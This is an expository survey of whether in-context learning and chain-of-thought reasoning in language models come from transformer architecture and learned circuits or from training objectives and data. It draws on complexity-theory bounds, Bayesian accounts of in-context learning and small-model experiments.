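# In-Context Learning and Chain-of-Thought Reasoning: Do They Come from Internal Structure or from Training Objectives?

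## The question and the terms it depends on

A large language model is a neural network trained mostly to predict the next word of existing text. Yet it can translate a phrase after two sample translations, work through an arithmetic problem in written steps, and follow a user's instructions. Researchers disagree about where these capabilities come from. Some attribute them to the network's design or to the circuits that form in it, and others to the training objective and the training text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) states that neither the architecture nor the training method explicitly encourages a model to represent or manipulate symbols, but even GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, solved school mathematics problems in steps that look much like human symbolic reasoning.

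Calling these capabilities "emergent", as many papers do, does not explain what causes them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) collects the definitions in use. Under the most common definition, an ability is emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. A looser one includes anything that develops implicitly during next-word training.

### One prompt for each capability

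In-context learning means inferring a task from the prompt, usually from examples, and performing it without any change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with the prompt "hello->bonjour", "thank you->merci", "goodbye->". The prompt contains no instruction to translate into French, so the model has to infer the task from the two completed pairs.

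In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically supplied 10 to 100 such examples. They deliberately left the mechanism open, explaining in a footnote that their term covers both a model that learns a new task on the spot and one that recognises a task from its training. Recognition seems likelier for French greetings, since any large training corpus contains French, but it can hardly fully explain how a model learns a code that someone has just made up.

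Lampinen and colleagues use the term much more broadly, for any sequence task in which earlier context lowers the error on later predictions. This includes instructions, role-play prompts and working out what a pronoun refers to. They point out that most research on mechanisms concerns the narrower kind that uses examples, so a circuit that explains the French prompt may not explain the rest.

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer and can read back as it continues. In the standard example, from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a model is asked how many apples a cafeteria has left if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt also contained a solved problem about tennis balls. When that solution gave only the final number, the model answered 27. When the solution included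 the reasoning, the model wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. This is also in-context learning, since the model learns from an example in the prompt to write out its steps. Later prompts left out the example and just asked for reasoning steps, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

Instruction following means doing what a prompt asks, where a plain text predictor might merely continue the text. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might well begin writing similar phrases. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model predicts a pattern as if the request were text on a random webpage, where such a prompt may well appear in a list of others. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training, produced the answer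 that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back. The difference is one of degree, because models without any instruction training already adapt somewhat to a prompt such as "Translate English to French", as Lampinen and colleagues point out.

### Inside a transformer, and what training changes

Standard language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each position. Each layer uses these lists to compute an update, then adds it to them. The running total is called the residual stream. Attention heads add information copied from earlier positions to the current one, and the way a head distributes its weight over those positions is its attention pattern. Feed-forward blocks also add to the residual stream, but process each position separately. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 layers, 96 attention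 heads per layer, and 12,288 numbers per position.

After the last layer, the network converts the final position's numbers into a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each written step in a chain of thought therefore becomes input for every later position, so it can affect the tokens that follow, including the answer.

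Training sets the weights by optimising some quantity, the training objective. In the first and longest phase that quantity is next-token prediction loss. For a text of *T* tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

the average penalty for having given the true next token a low probability. A probability of one half costs 0.69, and one in a hundred costs 4.6. A model with only this training is a base model.

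Post-training follows pretraining and takes two main forms. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same kind of loss but changes the text, so the model learns to predict demonstrations of good answers. Reinforcement learning changes the objective. The model produces whole answers, a scoring procedure gives each a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. For InstructGPT, people wrote demonstrations and ranked outputs, and a second model learned to predict the rankings and supplied the reward. In training for reasoning, the reward may simply be whether the final answer is correct. Objective and data are therefore separate factors, although people arguing about "training" often conflate them.

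OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggested that post-training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had. The argument was that InstructGPT's extra training used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training, which seemed too little to teach much that was new. This inference is reasonable, but it is based on the amount of training rather than an examination of the model's internals.

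### Two meanings of "internal structure"

"Internal structure" can refer to the architecture, which is fixed before training and includes the network's depth and its use of attention. It can also refer to learned structure, the circuits and representations that training produces in the weights. An untrained GPT-3 already has all 9,216 of its attention heads, but it can't do anything useful. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) contrast modern networks, which start large and unorganised and acquire their structure during training, with classical statistical models, whose structure is chosen by the statistician.

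Explaining a capability by the model's architecture competes with explaining it by training, but explaining it by learned structure does not, at least not in any simple way, because training produces that structure. The objective and data shape the weights, and the weights produce the behaviour when given a prompt. The loss function can affect an answer only through the weights. So if "structure" means learned structure, choosing between structure and objective means choosing between two points on one causal path.

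In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of small language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random initialisations of each. In one task, the prompt contained a sequence and then repeated all but its last token, which the model had to predict. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, though at different points in training. In the training run they plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed near zero and then jumped.

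The team then compared the first checkpoint that could do the task with the one just before it. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt but replaced the attention patterns of chosen heads with those from the later checkpoint. Changing sixteen heads closed most of the performance gap. Two of the patterns were easy to interpret. One head attended to the previous token, and another acted much like an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

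So a change in learned structure was enough to bring out the behaviour without further training. The result is limited because the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the prompt under test, and the earlier checkpoint already contained everything else the task needs. They isolated the difference between having the capability and just missing it, which is less than the full mechanism. Models with different random initialisations also ended up with different capabilities despite having the same size, kind of training data and objective, so architecture and training together did not determine the outcome.

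### What "follows from" can mean

The claim that a capability follows from something about a model has at least three readings:

1. The architecture makes the capability possible, in that some setting of the weights would perform the task.
2. Training selects the capability, in that this objective on this data leads to such a setting and not to another.
3. A circuit carries the capability out, in that particular components of the trained model produce the behaviour when it runs.

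All of these claims can be true of one capability at once, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. The tests for them share a form that Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, take from the philosophy of science: X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while everything else in the system stays fixed. Researchers can test what an architecture contributes by varying it while keeping the objective and data fixed. They can test what training selects by keeping the architecture fixed and changing the objective or the data, preferably not both. They can test whether a circuit carries out a behaviour by running a trained model on a prompt and altering the component.

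An experiment that changes the training data can hold the other starting conditions fixed, but not the learned structure, because the data affect the model's abilities through that structure. If one architecture succeeds after training and another fails, the second may be incapable of the task, or training may not have found the right weights. A proof that suitable weights exist, or that none can, gives a clearer answer about what an architecture can do than any trained model. An experiment can occasionally settle this too. For example, when one small Pythia model learns repetition and another of the same size does not, the architecture cannot be the reason the second failed.

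Baherwani and colleagues also varied the factors separately on an artificial task. A small transformer was given 16 random bits and had to predict 16 more, each of which recorded whether the sum of three particular earlier bits was odd or even. The training objective was next-token prediction throughout.

- Changing the data altered what the model could learn. Patterns that involved very few or very many of the earlier bits remained learnable, while intermediate ones became harder as the sequence grew, and with 32 bits the model did not learn them at all.
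- Changing the architecture mattered too: an MLP-Mixer, which combines positions through a feed-forward network in place of attention, beat the transformer by an order of magnitude at learning the correct pattern. This was a single artificial task, so it is no general verdict on attention.
- Adding the correct pattern directly to the heads' attention scores let the transformer learn the task smoothly and almost at once. The slow part had been finding where to look.

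A result of any of these kinds could appear in an abstract as "the capability depends on attention", and the claims would differ.

Many of the best-known results about language models come from functional tests, which examine only inputs and outputs. Mechanistic tests change something inside the model and measure the effect on the output, for instance by ablation (switching a component off) or activation patching (replacing activations, the numbers computed on one input, with those from another run). Millière and Buckner show why the difference matters using tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs to others. In one study, GPT-3 performed about as well as nine-year-olds on classic stories about false beliefs, but in another, minor changes to the stories badly hurt the models' performance. The original score was not enough to tell whether the model had tracked beliefs or matched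 familiar patterns. Mistakes don't prove that a competence is missing either, since people make mistakes in skills they have. Decoding information from a model's activations is also not enough, because the model may not use that information. Intervention provides stronger evidence, but several mechanisms may still fit the results, a problem known as non-identifiability.

### Who holds what

The projection view is that a capability seen in tests is the outward effect of a change in the model's internal computation. The weak version of this view is hard to deny, because two networks that respond differently to the same prompt must be computing something different. To make it a substantial claim, one must specify what kind of change took place.

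In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) would reserve "emergence" for successful performance together with new, simplified internal representations that are responsible for it. A sudden jump in test scores is not enough, because a program missing its final control loop will also go from failure to success when someone adds the loop, without any significant internal reorganisation. One transformer trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board, but they judged the evidence that this representation caused its predictions to be weak, so they did not call the result emergence. Their definition sets out what must be shown before a capability counts as emergent, so one can accept it and still doubt that most capabilities qualify. They also say that nobody yet knows which tasks require a qualitative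 internal change and which require only a larger model.

Wang (2026) argues similarly in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that multi-step reasoning happens mainly in the sequence of hidden states, the activations inside the network, and that the written reasoning is a "partial interface" to it. If Wang is right, interventions on hidden states should alter the reasoning even where the text is absent or misleading. One alternative is that the written steps themselves do the reasoning, in which case editing a step should affect the answer more than any other change that uses the same amount of computation. Another is that extra tokens help because they add computation, in which case meaningless filler should often do nearly as well. Wang regards the hidden-state account as the best default, with exceptions for some tasks, but concedes that existing studies rarely hold the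 amount of computation fixed. This is a major limitation, because the three accounts are difficult to tell apart without that control.

A different tradition explains behaviour by the problem a model was trained to solve, regardless of which circuit solves it. Its main statement is *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which borrows the strategy from biology and cognitive science. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year, depends on stored seeds much more than the related scrub jay does, so one can correctly predict that it has a better spatial memory without examining either bird's brain. McCoy and colleagues reasoned in the same way from a language model's training task, training data and architecture. They predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should be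 irrelevant.

By Bayes' rule, the best output for a given input maximises P(input | output) × P(output). In a cipher, only one output fits the input, so P(output) should not affect the answer. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly is left with several candidates and tends to choose the more probable sentence. Consistent with this, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher with 51% accuracy when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

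This is a functional result. McCoy and colleagues work at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves and leaves the procedure open. They do not claim that the network computes the two factors. They say only that the hard cases are more difficult for models, not that models cannot do them.

The effect also persisted after the training objective changed. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview version of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on ciphers rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare versions of a task had mostly disappeared, but it returned when the tasks were harder. Since o1 presumably also went through a great deal of next-word training, and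 OpenAI did not publish the details, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the pattern each phase produced.

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used rational analysis, which treats behaviour as the best adaptation to the data under given constraints, to predict the outputs of small transformers almost perfectly without access to their weights. They sort research on in-context learning by whether it addresses what strategy a model follows, when it follows it, how the network implements it, or why the model learned it. An answer to "why" does not contradict an answer to "how", and a fair part of the dispute over structure and objectives comes from people answering different questions.

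Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hold that training data shape a model's internal structure, which in turn determines how the model behaves on inputs unlike those it trained on. Many settings of the weights can reach the same loss, and some of them solve the problem in qualitatively different ways, so they agree on the training data but differ on other inputs. If this is right, the objective and the data can predict broad tendencies, such as a preference for probable sentences, without determining what a particular model will do in an unfamiliar case. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical link between structure and generalisation remains unclear. Identically built Pythia models turned out differently, which is some evidence for their view, at least for small networks, and against the view that architecture, objective and data are enough to determine how a model will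 behave without examining the trained model itself.

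## Theory of architecture: what written steps let a transformer compute

Proofs about architecture concern what a transformer could compute with the best possible weights, and how that changes when it can write intermediate steps.

### One pass through a fixed number of layers

To produce a token, a transformer runs through its layers once, in order. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so a longer prompt adds parallel computation but no more sequential steps. GPT-3 uses the same 96 layers whether the prompt has ten tokens or two thousand. If a task takes a thousand operations, each depending on the result of the one before, the network has to fit them all into those 96 layers.

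Written steps loosen this limit because each one is fed back in at the first layer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero. The longest chain of dependent operations can then grow with the number of written steps. This requires the tokens to carry intermediate results. In the original work on chain-of-thought prompting, models that wrote only a row of dots before answering did no better than models that answered directly. Li and colleagues' theory accounts for this, since a dot carries no intermediate result back to the first layer.

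### Five objects and eight swaps

Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in a row, and a prompt lists eight swaps. A model that writes the row after each swap produces this:

| Swap | Positions exchanged | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 4 | 1 and 5 | A E B D C |
| 5 | 4 and 5 | A E B C D |
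| 6 | 2 and 4 | A C B E D |
| 7 | 1 and 2 | C A B E D |
| 8 | 3 and 5 | C A D E B |

Each row depends only on the row above it and one swap, so computing it takes the same few dependent operations however long the list is.

A single pass has no earlier rows to read. It sees all eight swaps at once and needs a method with fewer stages. The obvious one is to combine neighbouring swaps before knowing where any object is. Swaps 1 and 2 together send whatever is in position 1 to position 5, position 3 to 1, and position 5 to 3. The network can work out the other three pairs at the same time. A second stage merges the four results into two:

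- Swaps 1 to 4 together send 1→1, 2→3, 3→5, 4→4 and 5→2.
- Swaps 5 to 8 together send 1→2, 2→4, 3→5, 4→3 and 5→1.

A third stage joins these halves. Object A starts in position 1, is still there after the first four swaps, and ends in position 2, as in the table.

This takes three stages, whereas the written method took eight, and each doubling of the list adds only one more. A list of 1,024 swaps needs ten stages, and a list of a million needs about twenty. A fixed number of layers still limits how long the list can be, but if each stage took one or two layers, a network as deep as GPT-3 could handle more swaps than any prompt could hold. So when a large model loses track after thirty swaps without written steps, its learned weights are a better explanation than depth alone.

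Some tasks don't have this problem. A network can add up a list of numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 7 in a fixed number of stages, because the order doesn't matter and it can just count how often each number occurs. It can also work out the result of a series of swaps among four objects in a fixed number of stages, even though the order of the swaps matters, but nobody has found a way to do this for five.

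### The class TC0

The complexity class TC0 contains the problems that a large number of simple gates can solve in a fixed number of stages. Formally, a problem is in TC0 if, for every input length *n*, some circuit of these gates solves it, where the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of *n* and the longest path from input to output doesn't grow with *n*. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, and a gate may read any number of inputs.

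A transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps fits inside this class. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (August 2026), describes the usual proof, which builds a small circuit for each part of each layer and then joins the circuits. Attention averages over *n* positions, so its circuit needs MAJORITY gates. The joined circuit has fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed.

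This proof lets the number of bits in each activation grow with the logarithm of *n*, which is just enough to store a position in the prompt. Real hardware uses 16 or 32 bits regardless of prompt length. Li and colleagues proved that with a constant number of bits, and rounding after every addition as real chips do, a single pass can compute only functions in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no MAJORITY gates and can't determine whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of ones. Kolaitis and Sengupta find constant precision less informative, because a transformer then cannot spread its attention evenly over a long input, and most theorists prefer the logarithmic assumption.

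### How much a given number of steps adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, bounded the gain from both sides. Write CoT(*t*(*n*)) for the yes-or-no problems that some transformer solves after *t*(*n*) written steps on an input of length *n*. Then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}\big(t(n)^2+n^2\big),$$

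where TIME(*t*) contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves in about *t* steps, and the tilde means ignoring logarithmic factors. The left half holds because a transformer can imitate a Turing machine at one machine step per written step, and the right half because an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer in roughly squared time.

With logarithmic precision and the August survey's updates, the results are these:

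| Written steps | No transformer can go beyond | Suitable weights can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | TC0 | All of TC0, if the activations may widen as inputs grow |
| About log *n* | TC0 | Nothing beyond TC0 |
| About *n* | Roughly *n*² time | Every regular language, including swap-tracking |
| A power of *n* | P | All of P |

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input length *n*. A regular language is a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in one reading of the input. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so a machine with 120 states can track their order.

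The bound in the second row has tightened since 2023. Merrill and Sabharwal could only show that a transformer with logarithmically many steps stays within L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory, which may be larger than TC0. They knew of no concrete problem where so few steps would help. Li and colleagues supplied a tighter argument, and Kolaitis and Sengupta now give TC0 as the bound. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, ten written steps of one bit each allow only 1,024 different chains. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every step follows from the ones before, so writing the steps one at a time adds no computational power in principle.

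The constructions behind the lower rows show how much a proof may assume. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer cannot store the Turing machine's tape, but its written tokens record every move. To find the symbol under the machine's head, the transformer adds up the past movements to get the head's current position, finds the last step at which the head was there, and reads the symbol written then. In Li and colleagues' construction, each written step computes one gate of a circuit. Attention fetches the gate's inputs, and the feed-forward block applies the gate. The position encoding, the vector that marks each token's place in the text, contains the circuit's wiring diagram. Their proof allows different weights for every input length, whereas a deployed model uses the same weights for all lengths.

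Merrill and Sabharwal use one transformer for all input lengths, but they idealise it in other ways. Each head averages equally over its top-scoring positions and ignores the rest, a position cannot attend to itself, and each layer may normalise a selected part of its input before using it. Standard transformers do none of this exactly. The claims about what steps make possible depend on these assumptions, but the upper limits do not. The idealised attention may be unnecessary, since Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 result that ordinary softmax attention can simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited. Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running a large model for polynomially many steps is probably impractical.

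### Which limits are proved and which are conjectured

The table shows that a linear number of steps is enough to track swaps, but not that a single pass fails. A single pass fails if the problem lies outside TC0. The usual argument that it does relies on another class, NC1, whose circuits have two-input gates and a depth that grows with log *n*, much like the merging tree above. David Barrington proved in 1986 that every NC1 problem translates into tracking rearrangements of five objects. A fixed-depth method for five objects would therefore put every NC1 problem in TC0. Most complexity theorists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible. For the hardest problems in P, a single pass fails under the weaker conjecture that TC0 differs from P.

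Both were still open in August 2026. Kolaitis and Sengupta state that nobody knows whether TC0 equals P. Since NC1 lies inside P, a proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would also show that TC0 differs from P. Known methods were far from such a proof. TC0 allows any fixed depth and any polynomial number of gates, but even for depth two, the known lower bounds had stayed below a quadratic number of gates for a decade until Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) raised them past it in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*.

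AI systems have proved so much in this field since August that a source from then may be out of date. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of October 2026 included major results in complexity theory, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reviewed in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). A proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, followed in November. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof offers no technique for separating ordinary complexity classes, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. No proof separating TC0 from NC1 or from P seems to have appeared by early December.

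With constant precision, the limit can be proved without a conjecture. Let each 1 in a string stand for swapping the objects in positions 1 and 2 of a row, and each 0 for leaving the row unchanged. The objects end in their original order exactly when the number of 1s is even, which AC0 circuits cannot determine for long strings. So a single pass at constant precision provably fails on long enough lists of swaps, and linearly many written steps provably suffice. However, most theorists find the assumption of constant precision less useful.

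### From existing weights to trained ones

These theorems concern only what the architecture makes possible. A proof that no suitable weights exist means no training could succeed on inputs of every length, but a proof that they exist doesn't show that training finds them or that a deployed model uses them. A model might write out correct rows while computing the answer by the merging method inside its layers. Only interventions can settle whether it does, though researchers have found circuits that track state in some trained models. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating the formal results to trained models a central challenge for the field.

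Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on rearrangements of five objects. Some models learned only from final answers, while others learned to write the intermediate arrangements and could read them back. A third group had to predict the same intermediate arrangements at the positions of the original input, so it had the extra training signal but could not build on its own output. Only the models that wrote steps solved the task well. Accuracy for the others mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five numbers. On addition modulo 7, which has a shortcut, shallow models with only the extra signal handled moderately long inputs.

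The extra group makes this a good experiment because it shows that the gain doesn't come merely from more labels. The experiment shows less clearly that the architecture caused the failures. For short lists, the merging method fits into a modest number of layers, so weights that solve the task may well have existed and training may have missed them. The theorem concerns lists that grow without bound, so it can't establish whether the architecture or the training caused these failures. Li and colleagues also wrote the correct chains themselves and trained a separate model for each input length.

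Yang, Li and Wipf (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, study the gap for tasks learned from examples in the prompt. They call a task learnable in context if, for some setting of the weights, the transformer acts as a learning procedure whose expected error on a new case falls below any chosen level with high probability, given enough examples. When the examples include intermediate steps, the procedure can fit a separate rule to each step and chain the rules together, so the number of examples it needs depends on the hardest single step. For swap-tracking, that step is one swap, so the transformer only has to learn from the examples how a swap works.

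They also prove that, without intermediate steps, their procedure cannot learn sparse parity, the kind of odd-or-even task that Baherwani and colleagues gave their small transformer, from any number of examples. The rules it can fit in a single step include no good approximation, but it can learn the task when given suitable intermediate steps. The proof covers one family of procedures and doesn't rule out every transformer. Experiments with existing language models supported the general idea. Accuracy improved as the hardest step became easier, regardless of how complex the whole task was. On two difficult Boolean functions, the right steps sometimes raised accuracy from near guessing to near perfect.

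"Learnable" here refers only to learning within the prompt. Yang and colleagues choose the weights by hand so that the layers carry out gradient descent on the examples, and their network gets deeper as the number of reasoning steps grows. This is another proof that suitable weights exist, but it is more informative because it also identifies which worked examples should help.

*How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, November 2026) studies training itself. The task is linear regression: given *L* noisy examples, estimate a hidden list of *D* numbers. The worked solution is a series of *K* estimates, each improving on the last by one step of gradient descent. A single simplified attention layer learns to predict the next estimate from the current one and the examples. It then runs on its own outputs for more steps than any solution in its training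 data. Takanami and Pehlevan train only one *D* × *D* matrix, which gives the loss a single minimum, so they can calculate the result of training.

If each problem has more examples than dimensions, the result depends on one quantity,

$$\varphi = \frac{M(K-1)}{D},$$

where *M* is the number of training problems. The matrix has *D*² unknown entries, and every worked step after the first supplies *D* equations. (The first step starts from zero, so it gives no information about how to use an existing estimate.) When φ exceeds 1 the equations pin down the matrix, and the model has learned gradient descent itself, which it can continue past step *K*. With 100 dimensions, two-step solutions to just over 100 problems would do, and so would eleven-step solutions to just over ten. With fewer examples than dimensions the threshold rises from 1 to *D*/*L*.

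Below the threshold, long chains usually fail in one of two ways. Either each step adds a little error that nothing removes, so the squared error grows with the square of the number of steps, or each step multiplies the existing error, which then grows exponentially. When the prompts contain few examples, adding worked steps to the training data can at first make long chains worse, because the model learns to use its current estimate before it learns to use it correctly. Takanami and Pehlevan saw the error on long chains rise and fall in the same way when they trained all the weights, including those of a two-head softmax layer, though the two kinds of failure weren't clearly separate in that case.

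This model is still far from a language model because it passes vectors back to itself instead of writing words, and every step repeats the same operation. Within this setting, with the architecture and next-step objective held fixed, the amount of worked data determines whether the model learns a rule it can keep applying or one whose errors explode. The expressivity theorems cannot show this effect of data.

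## Theory of training: what the objective and the data predict

A model reaches the lowest possible next-token loss when its probabilities match those of the process that produced the text. One can therefore ask what a perfect predictor of some kind of text would do with a prompt, without examining any network. Suppose something hidden shapes a whole document, such as its topic or the rule behind a table. A perfect predictor has to infer it from the earlier tokens in order to predict the later ones. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning and Occam's razor*, write this as

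$$Q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{\tau} Q(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \tau)\; Q(\tau \mid x_{<t}),$$

where τ is the hidden variable. The last factor is the probability of each value of τ given the text so far, and the factor before it is the prediction that would follow if that value were correct. On this account a prompt with worked examples is evidence about τ, and in-context learning comes free with ordinary prediction. The theories differ over what τ is.

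### Inferring a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the next word. Short biographies tend to go from name to nationality to occupation, and to predict one well, a model has to identify the text as a biography. The same ability would let it identify the pattern in the prompt.

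In their mathematical version, each training document has a concept θ, drawn at random. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a chain of hidden states that each emit a token. A prompt looks odd under this process. In a biography "German" leads to an occupation and hardly ever to another person's name, so the joins between examples can count as evidence against the correct concept. Xie and colleagues proved that predictions still converge on the best possible ones as examples accumulate, provided that for every rival θ

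$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

The left side adds up how strongly each of an example's *k* tokens favours the true concept θ\* over the rival. The right side bounds how much the start of an example and the transition into it can favour the rival instead. Longer examples therefore help, and the questions provide useful evidence as well as the answers.

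The theorem assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly, and that the concept behind the prompt was one of the training concepts. To test it, the team trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept, when it was random text containing every possible token transition, and when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. The theory therefore explains only how a model recognises a familiar task, not how it learns a new one.

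One result is awkward for any account based on loss alone. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples in the prompt, the networks scored as follows:

| Network | Loss on held-out text | In-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and has no attention heads, learned in context much better than the transformers, even though it had the same data and objective and a slightly worse loss than the larger two. (The gap between 12 and 16 layers is within the margin of error.) The theory describes a perfect predictor, but real networks are imperfect. Prompts are very improbable as training text, so two networks can differ a lot on them with almost no effect on the average loss. Xie and colleagues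 suggest that the LSTM did well because it resembles a hidden Markov model, which would be an architectural explanation.

### Recombining familiar operations

A fixed list of concepts can't easily account for the tasks people give language models that no single document contains. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (Hahn and Goyal, 2023) replaces the list with a grammar, whose rules combine operations such as "capital of". One rule might apply the same operation to several objects in turn, as in a list. A prompt of countries and their capitals could in principle be a random string, but the grammar can describe it much more briefly as "capital of" repeated for different countries. An ideal predictor of text from this grammar gives more weight to the shorter description and so continues the pattern.

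Let D[τ<sub>φ</sub>] be the description length of a task φ, meaning the number of nodes in the grammar's tree for it, and let *R<sub>n</sub>* be the extra complexity of repeating an operation *n* times. Hahn and Goyal proved that the ideal predictor's errors, summed over prompts of every length up to *n* examples, are at most of order

$$R_n + \mathrm{D}[\tau_\varphi].$$

Each error gives the predictor information about the task, and the amount to learn is limited. If *R<sub>n</sub>* grows more slowly than *n*, the error rate must fall to zero. This guarantee depends on the language having an efficient way to repeat an operation. In a plain context-free grammar, where phrases expand independently of each other, *R<sub>n</sub>* is infinite and the guarantee does not hold.

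The same reasoning implies that written steps help, much as in Yang and colleagues' analysis. For a task that applies one function and then another, showing the intermediate result in the examples gives each step its own error bound. Each bound depends on the description of only one function, averaged over the possibilities for the other. Writing the intermediate result after the answer brings no such benefit, because the predictor must already have solved the combined task. The argument concerns how many examples it takes to identify a task, so it would apply even to a network of unlimited depth.

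The experiments used transformers with up to 85 million parameters, trained to predict the next token in four kinds of text generated from a miniature world of 30 objects and 10 functions.

| Training text | What the largest model learned to do in context |
|---|---|
| Lists of one function's inputs and outputs, much like prompts | Apply a function, and nothing else |
| Text from five fixed hidden Markov models, after Xie and colleagues | None of the tasks |
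| Text from a new hidden Markov model for each document | Some logical tasks, above chance |
| Scripts with loops, variables and conditions | Every group of tasks above chance, the simplest almost perfectly |

Removing loops or the introduction of variables from the scripts made in-context learning impossible, as the theorem implies, but removing if-then conditions did no visible harm. Two of the functions never appeared in the same script. When a task required composing them, even the largest model failed to answer directly, but the smallest succeeded if it wrote the intermediate result first. A few scripts happened to produce ready-made prompts. These made up under 0.02% of documents, and accuracies stayed about the same when all of them were removed.

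These results support the theory better than the theorem alone could, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and capacity. But the scripts repeat themselves within a document far more than ordinary prose does, and it is unclear how much of the effect depends on that level of repetition.

### Local text and written steps

Written steps add no new facts, so it isn't obvious why they improve an answer. One explanation, from circuit theory, is the extra computation they allow. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) focuses instead on which facts appear together in the training data. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and the page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages describe the climate of "the capital of France". A model that first writes "Paris" can use two associations it has seen often instead of one it has hardly seen.

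Their theorem concerns a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. The model trains only on pairs of neighbours. Its objective is the usual prediction loss plus a term that favours equal probabilities in every prediction. When this objective is minimised, the prediction for a pair of neighbours is a mixture of the true probabilities and equal probabilities. Distant variables never appear together in training, so only the added term affects the direct prediction of one from another, and that prediction gives every outcome equal probability.

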